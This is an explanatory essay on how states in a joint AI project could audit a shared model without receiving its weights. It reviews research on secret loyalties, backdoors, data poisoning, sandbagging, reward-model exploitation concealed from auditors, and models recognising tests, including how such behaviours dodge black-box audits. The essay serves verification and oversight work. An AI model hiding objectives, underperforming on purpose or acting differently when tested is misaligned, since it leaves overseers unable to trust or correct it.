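# How members of a joint AI project could audit a shared model without receiving its weights

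## Joint AI projects and the reasons to keep the weights in one place

In a joint AI project, several states fund one advanced AI model and govern its development together. Proposals for such projects borrow from earlier intergovernmental ventures such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. Auditing becomes a question when the finished model stays on guarded premises controlled by a host, which is the state, or the operator on its territory, that physically holds the machines. The other members can vote and use the model, but they have no copy to run themselves. An audit is how they check, without a copy, whether the model is safe and behaves as they agreed it should.

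### What weights are, and why a copy cannot come back

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of additions and multiplications that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and the largest models have trillions of them. Training adjusts the weights step by step, over weeks or months and on thousands of processors, and they come to encode nearly everything the model can do. The program that runs the model is short by comparison and contains little that is secret, so a state with the weights and enough processors could run the model on its own.

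The public uses a model as part of a larger system, which includes written instructions that the model receives before each conversation, filters that screen questions and answers, and tools for searching the web or running code. Much the same model can therefore reach different users in different forms. In June 2026 the US company Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a restricted group of users and Fable 5 to the public, and Mondaq's legal commentary *License To Model* (2026) describes Fable 5 as essentially Mythos 5 with safety guardrails built in. A state that receives only the weights can run the model without the filters. It can also train the model further, and a modest amount of training on chosen examples can weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests or replace it with a different behavior.

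An owner that shares a model's weights cannot be sure of getting every copy back. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector can weigh returned uranium to detect a shortfall, but a lender cannot tell how many duplicates of the weights exist, even if the borrower returns the drive or swears that it has wiped its machines. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the same fact about models whose weights anyone can download: developers lose control of them after publication. Giving a copy to one friendly government is a much smaller step than publishing it, but the lender still loses control, because it then depends on that government's honesty and security. Time reduces the risk only partly, because a model loses commercial value as newer ones overtake it but keeps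 any ability it has to, say, design a pathogen.

### The projects on paper

No group of states jointly owns one of the world's most capable AI models and keeps it under guard for its members. Bostrom (2025) observed in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that no international body was running a frontier AI project and that, as far as the public knew, no national government was either.

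The closest project since then is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's press release, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes a non-profit research laboratory with more than €1 billion for its first phase, of which private partners have pledged €800 million over five years. The states plan to add 100 million hours of processor time a year, or roughly 11,400 processors running continuously. That is substantial for research, but well short of what the leading companies train on. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027. The founders promise open science, but the same article reports that the launch documents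 do not settle the licences for models and their parameters. The problem of auditing without the weights will arise only if EFAI withholds some of them, since every member will have a copy of any it publishes.

The evidence on projects with guarded weights therefore consists of designs. One of the most concrete is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill set out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for the research organisation Forethought. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people do, and more cheaply. He calls the note closer to work in progress than to a finished publication and does not plan to take the research further. He expects to be wrong on many specifics, but includes them so that others can criticise them.

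Nine states would found the project. Five of them (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with one another, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. Members would promise not to train their own models with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's approval. Half of the project's computing power would be in the US and half in other founding states.

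Votes follow equity. The US holds 52%, and the other eight founders share 15%. MacAskill reserves another 10% for all countries in good standing, including outsiders that have agreed not to train frontier models, and leaves 23% for later investors. Companies may own shares but may not vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US can take them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. These include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and which constraints to put on its behaviour, such as not being loyal to any single country. The overview of the research, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), presents it as the core of the plan that states other than the US get real influence over only a small number of decisions.

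The second condition, the count of founders, matters more than it seems to. In the early years few outside states will have bought in, and companies' shares carry no votes. If only the nine founders voted, the US would cast 52 of 67 points, about 78%, and could carry a two-thirds vote by itself. The need to win over five other founders would then be the only check on it. Yet the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits that condition and asks only for two thirds of the vote share. A prospective member would want the condition restored. It would also want audits added to the list of major decisions, which doesn't mention them, though a generous reader might count them under enforcement of the project's agreements. The founders' only direct control over the model would be one part of a split decryption key and access to an off-switch.

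Bostrom's own design, open global investment, has no treaty organisation. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by the host government, and investors anywhere, including foreign governments, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Governments would influence the model as shareholders and as regulators of their home markets. He argues that this would be quicker to set up, since company law already exists, and that investors with money at stake would resist a seizure by the host. He is wary of a "CERN for AGI", a laboratory that states operate jointly, partly because of security. Its staff would come from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, and he sees no easy way to prevent espionage before a model is safe to release.

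Project Tapestry, an open consortium that the AI Alliance coordinates, has no host with weights to withhold from the other partners. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) reports that the project's teams have coordinated training across four distant sites while each site kept its data at home, and that the partners are to keep control of their own models. The drawback is that if the partners ever produced a dangerous capability, it would reach all of them at once.

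### The host's case for refusing copies

Theft is the most obvious reason. Every extra copy adds a site to guard, with its own staff and network. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a well-defended site has a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, and that sites fail independently. The risk is then 2% with one site and 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%, with nine. The real figure could be higher, because a thief may target the weakest site. MacAskill's plan would still carry some of this added risk, since a data centre in Japan or Germany cannot run the model without the weights in some form. But in practice one party would guard the weights, which avoids nine national copies under nine sets of security rules.

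The draft treaty's definition of a "secure" model also comes close to ruling out giving members copies. A model counts as secure only if nobody can steal it, even with a state's cyberattack capabilities, and nobody can realistically alter it into an unsafe one. A member with a working copy could alter it in its own data centre, so handing out copies would fail the second condition however well each member guarded its own.

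The risk of misuse is one reason to keep the weights in one place. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered a public-private collaborative that would develop or acquire advanced AI and spread its benefits. They argued that such a body would find it hard to give many countries access to powerful general-purpose systems without also spreading dangerous uses. They suggested restricting the movement of the weights, and said it may be necessary to exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends. A host can apply the same reasoning to a government it trusts today, because that government may be replaced and its successor would still have the copy.

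The last reason is to protect the project's lead. MacAskill wants the project to be far enough ahead of its competitors that it can slow down for some months at a dangerous moment. He also wants tight security so that outsiders cannot steal the weights and build something more advanced and less safe on top of them, which costs far less than starting from nothing. Members have some reason to discount this argument when it comes from the host, because the lead is also the host's private advantage. MacAskill himself lists the chance to entrench US dominance in AI as one of the plan's attractions for Washington.

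Keeping the weights at one guarded site does not remove every risk. Ho and colleagues point out that people with access to a model's outputs can use them to train an imitation, a technique called distillation, without access to the weights. A single site also does nothing to restrain the country that hosts it. Bostrom, whose concern is the host, gives a reason to move weights out of that country: if a company keeps some of its data centres and perhaps its weights abroad, its home government cannot seize everything at once.

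### Why the members mind

Events in June 2026 illustrated the members' side of the argument. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and Fable (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). The order of 12 June covered every foreign national, inside or outside the US. Because Anthropic could not reliably identify its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). Two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, and it later lifted the restrictions on both models.

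Treaty members would have a stronger claim than these customers of a company, but the machines would still be on the host's territory and within reach of its police. The legal reasoning behind the order should worry members as much as the interruption did. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated access to a model as itself an export, and required licences even for foreign nationals whom Anthropic employed in the US. On that reading, a member's inspector would need an export licence before typing a question into the shared model, even inside an American data centre. A joint project hosted by the US would need a standing exemption for its auditors.

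Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a Paris conference in December that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, as Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports. In October Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). A state that joins such a coalition to escape dependence on Washington, but ends up depending on whichever partner holds the weights, gains less than it hoped. Unless it can check the model, it also has to take the host's word for what the model is and how it behaves.

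### Checking without a copy

How much an auditor can check depends first on its access to the model. With black-box access, it can only send queries and read the replies. With grey-box access, it also sees some of the model's internals, such as part of the calculations behind a reply. With white-box access, it can inspect all the internals, including the weights. The host can grant white-box access without handing over the weights, because the auditor can inspect the model on the host's premises and leave with only its findings.

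The members can arrange such a check in three main ways. They can run their own test software beside the weights in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. They can send national inspectors to examine the machines, records and model on site, under rules that protect the host's secrets. Or they can leave the testing to their safety institutes, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute that examine advanced models, usually by querying them from outside.

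## What members would want to check, and what a copy of the weights would settle

Members may distrust a host for different reasons. One may fear that the model is dangerous. Another may accept that the tested model is safe but suspect that the host runs a different one in private, and further tests of the same model will not reassure that member. Members therefore need to identify which doubts they have before they choose a way to check.

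Research on AI agreements covers some of what members would want to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, says governments need to know where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting systems can do.

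*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an inspector four things to establish: that a state trained and ran its declared models as it claims, that those models have the properties the rules require, that nobody uses the known data centres for anything undeclared, and that no large hidden data centres exist. The RAND working paper has not been peer reviewed, but its division is close to the one nuclear inspectors use. The four checks correspond to four of the members' questions, which concern identity, safety, use and completeness. Members of a joint project also depend on a model that someone else holds, so they have two more worries, hidden behaviour and continuity.

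### Six questions

The safety question is whether the model can do grave harm or help someone else do it. Under MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought, a model is safe if the project has tested it extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of it, and if it cannot help rogue actors with plans such as making a novel bioweapon. A member might test the second condition by having its own virologists question the model for a week. But Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), discussing a project under direct US government control in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that a powerful enough model could copy itself off the developer's machines even before its training is complete.

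Identity is whether the model the members tested is the one in use. Suppose the host lets the members test a version in March, then trains it a little further in April for its own ministries. The members then have results for the March model but none for the April one. Baker and colleagues give a subtler example. An auditor who finds that a model helps attackers may want to know whether somebody trained its safeguards away or whether they were never good enough. That depends on the model's history, which the auditor cannot learn from its replies.

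Hidden behaviour is trained into a model but appears only under conditions an auditor may not think to test. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of subverted model. The easiest to catch has a systematic political slant. Existing test suites can reliably identify the slant, but developers struggle to remove it because they cannot easily trace it to particular examples among trillions of fragments of training text. The second kind has a basic backdoor, which makes it behave maliciously when its input contains a trigger phrase. The most sophisticated kind has a secret loyalty, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines as a tendency, not disclosed to operators, auditors or users, to advance a specific actor's interests. Such a model could give members sound advice on trade law, but slightly worse advice to any member negotiating with the host.

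*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes secret loyalties that range from narrow to broad. At the narrow end, a model inserts a particular flaw into code when it sees a password. At the broad end, it looks for chances to help its beneficiary in every conversation and decides for itself how to do so. Experimenters have so far built only narrow versions. The paper also gives a mild example from a deployed product. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended.

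Someone other than the host could benefit from poisoning the model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* names a foreign power with skilled hackers, a company insider and a misaligned AI system as possible attackers. In any of these cases, the host might know as little about the attack as the members do, which gives it a selfish reason to welcome their auditors.

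Members would want to check how the model is used, meaning who runs it, for what purpose, and with which safeguards off. A host could run the same weights that the members tested, but without the filters, to plan cyberattacks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a few executives or officials could seize power, even in an established democracy, if they had exclusive access to AI better than the top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They consider the risk significantly higher if a single project develops all the most advanced systems, which is one of MacAskill's aims for the joint project. Their scenario assumes AI far more capable than anything available when they wrote. Researchers have paid less attention to use than to the control of training. For example, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concentrates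 on unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised deployment, such as in nuclear systems or military research, to future work.

Members would want to check that the host has not left anything out of its declarations, such as a second, stronger model that its defence ministry trains on the project's chips. Nuclear inspectors check a state's declarations for both correctness and completeness. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) adapts these tests to knowledge that one state shares with another, which should be authentic and complete. Completeness is much harder to check. Harack and colleagues note that a recipient can examine the research a state sends it, but may have no way of knowing about research the state did in secret.

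Continuity is whether members would still have the right to check the model after a quarrel. They could guard their own premises on the host's territory, as embassies do, but Harack and colleagues point out that the host could still take the site by force, and conclude that every scheme must allow for this even if it is unlikely. The host could also block access without force, since it controls which people and equipment reach the site. An export order like that of June 2026 could shut out the members' inspectors even if nobody intended to end the audits.

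### If a member received a full copy

Suppose the host gives Japan a drive with the current model's complete weights and the program that runs them, and Japan has the processors and engineers to use them.

Japan can then largely settle the safety question for itself. Its safety institute can ask the model millions of questions, including classified ones it would never show the host. It can also train away the model's refusals to find out what a thief would gain by doing the same. Some uncertainty remains because existing tests of AI risks are limited, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, and fuller access does not remove those limits. The drive does not include the host's filters, so Japan learns the worst the model can do but little about how well the filters work.

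A copy of the weights would secure Japan's access to that version only. Japan could keep testing it, including with methods invented later, but the host could refuse to hand over the next model. Leading companies' rules suggest how soon test results go out of date. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in September 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for new tests when effective compute, meaning processing power adjusted for better algorithms, had grown by factors of two, four and six respectively. A project that pays for unusually large training runs could well exceed those thresholds with each new model. After a quarrel, Japan might therefore know a lot about a model that the host had stopped using.

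A copy of the weights makes hidden behaviour easier to find but does not guarantee that Japan will find it. Japan can examine the model's internals and ask it the same question thousands of times, swapping one country's name for another's. It also has some idea whom to suspect. *AIs with Secret Loyalties* says that the link to a particular beneficiary gives defenders a place to start, and in a joint project the obvious candidates are few: the founding states, the contracted company and its executives, and some hostile powers. But researchers have already trained secret loyalties into openly available models, and auditors who could only ask the models questions failed to detect them. *A Research Agenda* warns that inspecting the internals may not be decisive either, because a special loyalty to a country can be hard to tell from ordinary knowledge about it.

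Davidson and colleagues recommend examining the training data and code along with the model, but Japan's drive contains neither the data nor the code. They also expect detection to be very difficult when a project is far ahead of the bodies that oversee it. MacAskill's limit on AI training outside the project would make that gap likely, because the members' specialists would have little chance to gain the necessary skills outside the project they were supposed to audit.

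A copy of the weights lets Japan be certain that the model it uses is the one it tested, but not that the host uses the same model. Japan can send identical questions to its copy and to the host's model and compare the replies, but it can reach the host's model only through a channel the host provides. The host might offer the declared model there while its ministries use another. Baker and colleagues raise the same objection to testing public AI products. Such tests miss private deployments, and a dishonest operator might recognise the tester from the wording of the questions or the network address.

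A copy of the weights doesn't show Japan how the host uses the model or whether the host has a better one. The file contains no record of who has run the model, so it would be identical even if the host were running ten thousand copies to produce disinformation. Baker and colleagues list sharing a specific model and sharing one's best model as separate rules, because the second also requires proof that the shared model outperforms all the developer's others. Still, if the copy is of the best model, the host no longer has exclusive access to it. This serves one of Davidson and colleagues' aims, which is to share powerful capabilities among several independent parties.

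### Whether to insist on a copy

The best argument for insisting on a copy of the weights is that every other form of audit needs the host's cooperation each time. A member with a copy can test the model as often as it likes, keep its methods secret, and re-examine it years later without asking anyone.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how useful it is to have a copy of the weights. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in 2026, argue that researchers anywhere can inspect these models and check them against standards without blind trust or special infrastructure between countries. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights are public. If a joint project kept its weights closed, Japan could know less about its ally's model than the US government knows about a Chinese one. The technical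 alternatives to sharing weights are also immature. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around verification that relies on chips and monitoring devices until research on these tools makes substantial progress.

The strongest reply is that giving members copies of the weights turns an agreement to pool resources into an agreement to transfer them, which is harder to verify. Harack and colleagues judge pooling agreements highly verifiable even today, because joint institutions tend by design to give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the shared resources. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community as a precedent that touched core state interests. When one state transfers knowledge or resources to another, the receiver has to convince the sender that it will not use them against the sender's interests, and they expect this risk to remain the limiting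 factor. They may be too optimistic about pooling in this case, since the uses of a model are harder to track than coal and steel, but that is equally a reason to worry about how members would use their copies.

More copies make this worse. If only the host has the weights, the other eight founders in MacAskill's plan each have one holder to check. If all nine have them, each founder has eight holders to check, which makes 72 relationships to verify instead of eight. Loke and Casper note that limited computing power is enough to improve an open model and direct it towards harm, for instance in biosecurity. Davidson and colleagues see a danger in leaders having a model without guardrails, and that danger would exist in all nine countries if each had the weights.

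Asking for a copy of the weights is also a poor use of a member's bargaining power. Baker and colleagues reason that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the violation it is least likely to be caught at. Suppose, for illustration, that a copy raises the chance of catching a dangerous declared model from 70% to 95%, while a secret training run has a 20% chance of discovery. A host that wants to cheat will train in secret, so the chance of catching it stays at 20%. The rule is a simplification, and they admit that it ignores small violations spread over several areas, but it still favours asking for inspections and records of computer use before asking for weights.

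Some of those substitutes are achievable. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection of data centres can often replace technical methods that do not yet exist. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

On safety, identity, use and completeness, the reply seems stronger than the demand for a copy of the weights. But it does not address the risk that the host closes the site. The split decryption key in MacAskill's plan partly addresses that risk. If the technology allows, six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. The US could not decrypt them alone, but the other eight founders could do so without the US, provided the parts they hold are enough to rebuild the file. They would have a copy only once a dispute arose.

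### Allies and rivals

How much proof a member needs depends on whom it distrusts. Most research on verification concerns rivals. Baker and colleagues look for methods that work against states determined to conceal what they do, and Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty may have to cover military and intelligence uses. Rivals also need to protect secrets from one another during the check. They have sometimes disclosed a great deal, as when the US and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But knowing where a base is does not give a rival the missiles, whereas anyone who receives the weights has the model. Rivals are therefore the least likely to be given a copy, though their distrust gives them the most reason to want one.

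An ally is more likely to worry about bias in the model's advice, or about what the host's next government will do. MacAskill's off-switch is there in case the US, an ally, takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI. Davidson and colleagues think the greatest risk of secret loyalties comes from leaders inside AI projects. If they are right, the threat may come from a small group within the host country, and the host's parliament has as much interest in an audit as the members do.

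Allies can also rely more on people, through whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need little new technology. Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are. One country would probably find it harder to keep a secret in a project with staff from nine countries than in a purely national laboratory.

A single project could include both allies and rivals of the host. MacAskill would encourage China to join, though not as a founder. If every member's inspectors had the same access, the host would have to limit it to what it could tolerate for a rival, and its allies would see less than they otherwise might. If access varied by member, those with less access would have another reason to suspect the host.

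## Levels of access and the search for hidden behaviour

Members without a copy of the weights can still have shallow or deep access to the model, and the depth determines which tests they can run and how much their auditors could carry away. No joint project has set levels of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not explain what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers the nearest guide, a proposed scheme for outside evaluators of company models. The scheme considers access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately, then combines them into three levels.

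### What each level permits

The lowest level pairs black-box access with minimal information, but evaluators still get more than a customer would. They can query a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and they can switch off the filters around it. They can also read the reasoning the model writes before answering. A member's chemists could then tell whether a poor answer about a nerve agent means that the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators at this level to find only obvious problems. Even so, the evaluators learn ways around the safeguards, and a patient one could collect enough replies to train an imitation of the model.

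The middle level adds grey-box access, which lets evaluators see log-probabilities, a record of how likely the model was to choose each piece of text. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. With queries alone, an evaluator would need tens of thousands of attempts to measure that rate, but with log-probabilities it can calculate the rate from the answer's text. Evaluators may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, to bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. This level of access reveals some of the host's design, because researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

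The highest level adds white-box access. Evaluators see the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes, and the gradients, which show how a small change to any number would alter the result. They can train a probe, a simple program that learns to detect from the activations whether the model is, for example, lying, and they can alter the activations while the model runs. They also receive a detailed breakdown of the training data, full reports of the developer's tests, and more than 20 working days. This level could leak the most, since a skilled evaluator might use activations and gradients to reconstruct parts of the weights. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. The evidence for its value therefore comes from openly available models and from companies' experiments on their own models.

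Members should be cautious about accepting one kind of access in place of another. Charnock and colleagues argue that even an evaluator with the entire training set would find it very hard to detect a backdoor by querying the model. Extra information also helps little if evaluators don't have time to read it. The EU code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most tests, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

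The same level of access can permit different techniques in different papers. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own examples as grey-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) allows it only for auditors with something close to full access. If a treaty promised members "grey-box access", the two sides could disagree about whether members may retrain the model, so listing the permitted techniques would be safer.

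### The case against querying alone

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of leading closed models consisted almost entirely of queries, as far as the public knew. They argue that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so queries can prove that a fault exists but not that there is none. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and whoever plants a hidden behaviour will choose a trigger that auditors are unlikely to guess.

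A model can pass a simple test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault, and the host of a joint project will see the members' questions unless something prevents it. Auditors cannot rule out such a fault by asking the model why it answered as it did, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them.

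Casper and colleagues add that internal access makes stronger tests possible. An auditor can use gradients to find which changes to an input will push the model towards failure, whereas an auditor with only queries has to search much less efficiently. Several of the strongest attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 were first developed through gradient searches on open models, then worked on the closed ones too. An auditor who can alter activations may also set off a hidden behaviour without finding the input that triggers it.

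This supports a more modest conclusion than the paper's title suggests. A clean result means somewhat more when it comes from white-box auditors, because they have more ways to find a fault. But they cannot try every input either, and they could rule out a fault only if they understood the model's calculations well enough to predict its behaviour. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have managed thorough analysis only for simple tasks.

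*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the opposite case, defending black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. It argues that replies accurately reflect how the system behaves in practice, that the method works on any kind of model, and that it carries fewer risks than deeper access. But the replies members receive show how the model behaves for the host's ministries only if the ministries use the same system and the model treats auditors like anyone else.

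Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models compete with white-box ones, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. If so, access to the internals might add little in practice, even if it adds a lot in principle.

### Experiments with planted objectives

Researchers can measure how much the level of access matters by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking others to find it, as Anthropic did in 2025. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the planted objective. Developers often train a model with a second model that scores its answers, and the scorer has systematic biases. Anthropic's model learned to exploit those biases and to conceal that it did so.

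Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the weights and samples of the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it despite extensive efforts.

The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it is weak evidence for it. If one team had failed for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without deeper access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so their success does not show which mattered more.

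In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them repeat the search thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained each version not to confess. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. After each investigation the agent submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

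The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat. It did best, at 51.6% to 58.0%, with tools that need only the target model's inputs and outputs. In these tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and the target model continued them in unusual formats, such as writing the user's side of the conversation. Tools that read or altered the target model's internals did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models trained most strongly not to confess.

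This weakens the case for insisting on white-box access, though by less than the figures suggest. The agent always kept its chat tools, so it cannot have lost information by looking inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that noisy tools distracted the agent. One tool, for example, made models claim faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. A skilled human team might make better use of the same output.

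The best black-box tools also need permissions that public services don't normally give users, such as permission to send the model raw text without the usual chat format. Members who settle for black-box access would want those permissions in writing.

Even the best methods left many behaviours undiscovered. The hardest models to audit had been trained on demonstrations of the behaviour and had also received the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The scoring was also more lenient than a real audit would be, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, whereas a member that made nine false accusations against its host would soon lose its access.

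*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the members' worry. The researchers trained three sizes of an open model, Qwen 2.5, to favour one politician. In about 70% of conversations where a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act. It almost never did so when the user held no such views or the politician was a different one.

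Lamerton and Roger then gave auditors increasing amounts of information and five standard ways of querying the model. Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when they also knew what triggered it. Once they knew whom the model favoured, between 0% and 17% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the method.

Even a 17% success rate is encouraging for members of a joint project. Each method had 30 attempts per model, so that rate means five revealing replies, and the untrained models gave none. Members can also draw up a short list of likely beneficiaries of a hidden loyalty. But Lamerton and Roger confirmed each detection by hand, already knowing what the loyalty was. When they mixed the planted examples with more ordinary training data, detection fell to 3% at most, while the loyalty survived. They did not test white-box methods, so their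 work does not show how much access to the model's internals would have helped.

Black-box access was also not enough to identify sandbagging models, Sheshadri and colleagues report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A sandbagging model deliberately underperforms so that evaluators underestimate it. This matters for the members' safety testing as well as their search for hidden behaviour, because a model that feigned ignorance of pathogens would appear safe when their virologists questioned it.

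### Planted behaviour that no auditor could find

In these experiments the auditors might have succeeded with better tools or more time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no feasible amount of effort would be enough. Their results concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications into "approve" and "reject".

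One construction uses digital signatures and works on any such model. A private key produces the signatures and a public key checks them. The dishonest developer adds a signature check to the model, so that an input with a valid signature gets whatever result the developer wants. Nobody can forge a signature without the private key, so an auditor who only sends queries will never see the altered behaviour. An auditor who could read the model's workings might notice the check.

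Another construction defeats that auditor too. It applies to certain learning algorithms that first draw random numbers and then build the model on them. The developer replaces these with numbers that look random to everyone else but contain a secret pattern. An auditor with the architecture, the weights and the training data still cannot detect the replacement.

Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. Banks and governments rely on similar assumptions, so this is a weakness in theory only. The more important limit is that the white-box result covers specific algorithms much simpler than the training of a large language model. It does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a language model, or that such a backdoor could contain something as flexible as loyalty to a country.

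The title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) states a further limit, concerning backdoors that an attacker plants by secretly adding bad examples to the training data. This limit would matter most for an outside attacker, because a host controls the whole training process and has more options than poisoned data. According to the theory, an audit of the finished model cannot give members a general proof that nothing is hidden in it.

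### What training records add

The host's training records, such as data, code, logs and internal test reports, show what somebody tried to teach the model. Casper and colleagues call access to these records "outside-the-box" access, and argue that it helps auditors design tests and trace faults to their source. Outside researchers have found hateful and abusive material that earlier reviews of widely used training sets had missed.

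A secret loyalty may be easiest to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger gave a commercial AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, 100 random conversations from each training set and asked it to rate how worrying each one was. It picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the set, though it raised more false alarms as the proportion fell. Querying the models trained on those same diluted sets had revealed almost nothing.

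More complicated behaviour may also leave more evidence. In the same study, a model learned a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger from fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty took much longer to instil. If that pattern holds in larger models, a versatile loyalty would need more planted data than a simple backdoor, giving an auditor more chances to find it.

A careful attacker could still make poisoned data hard to find. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If the training set had 100 million documents, a random sample of 100 would have about a 0.025% chance of including any of the 250. Members would therefore have to screen every document, on the host's machines and with software the members trusted.

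A dishonest host could more simply leave the planted examples out of the records it hands over. Members can therefore rely on the records only as far as there is proof that the declared data and code produced the model. Even that proof would not always be enough, because in Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box construction the developer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Members could prevent this particular attack by helping to choose those numbers.

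Charnock and colleagues' warning against substitution also applies here. Training data can show that someone tried to plant a behaviour, but only tests of the model can show whether it learned that behaviour.

### When the model recognises the test

Every test of behaviour assumes that the model acts as it would in ordinary use, but this assumption has become doubtful. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research in which leading models, when asked, distinguished records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance.

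The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In some experiments, researchers made a model more or less aware that it was in a test, and its behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In others, adding or removing the model's written remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on its answers. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so an auditor who reads its reasoning may miss this.

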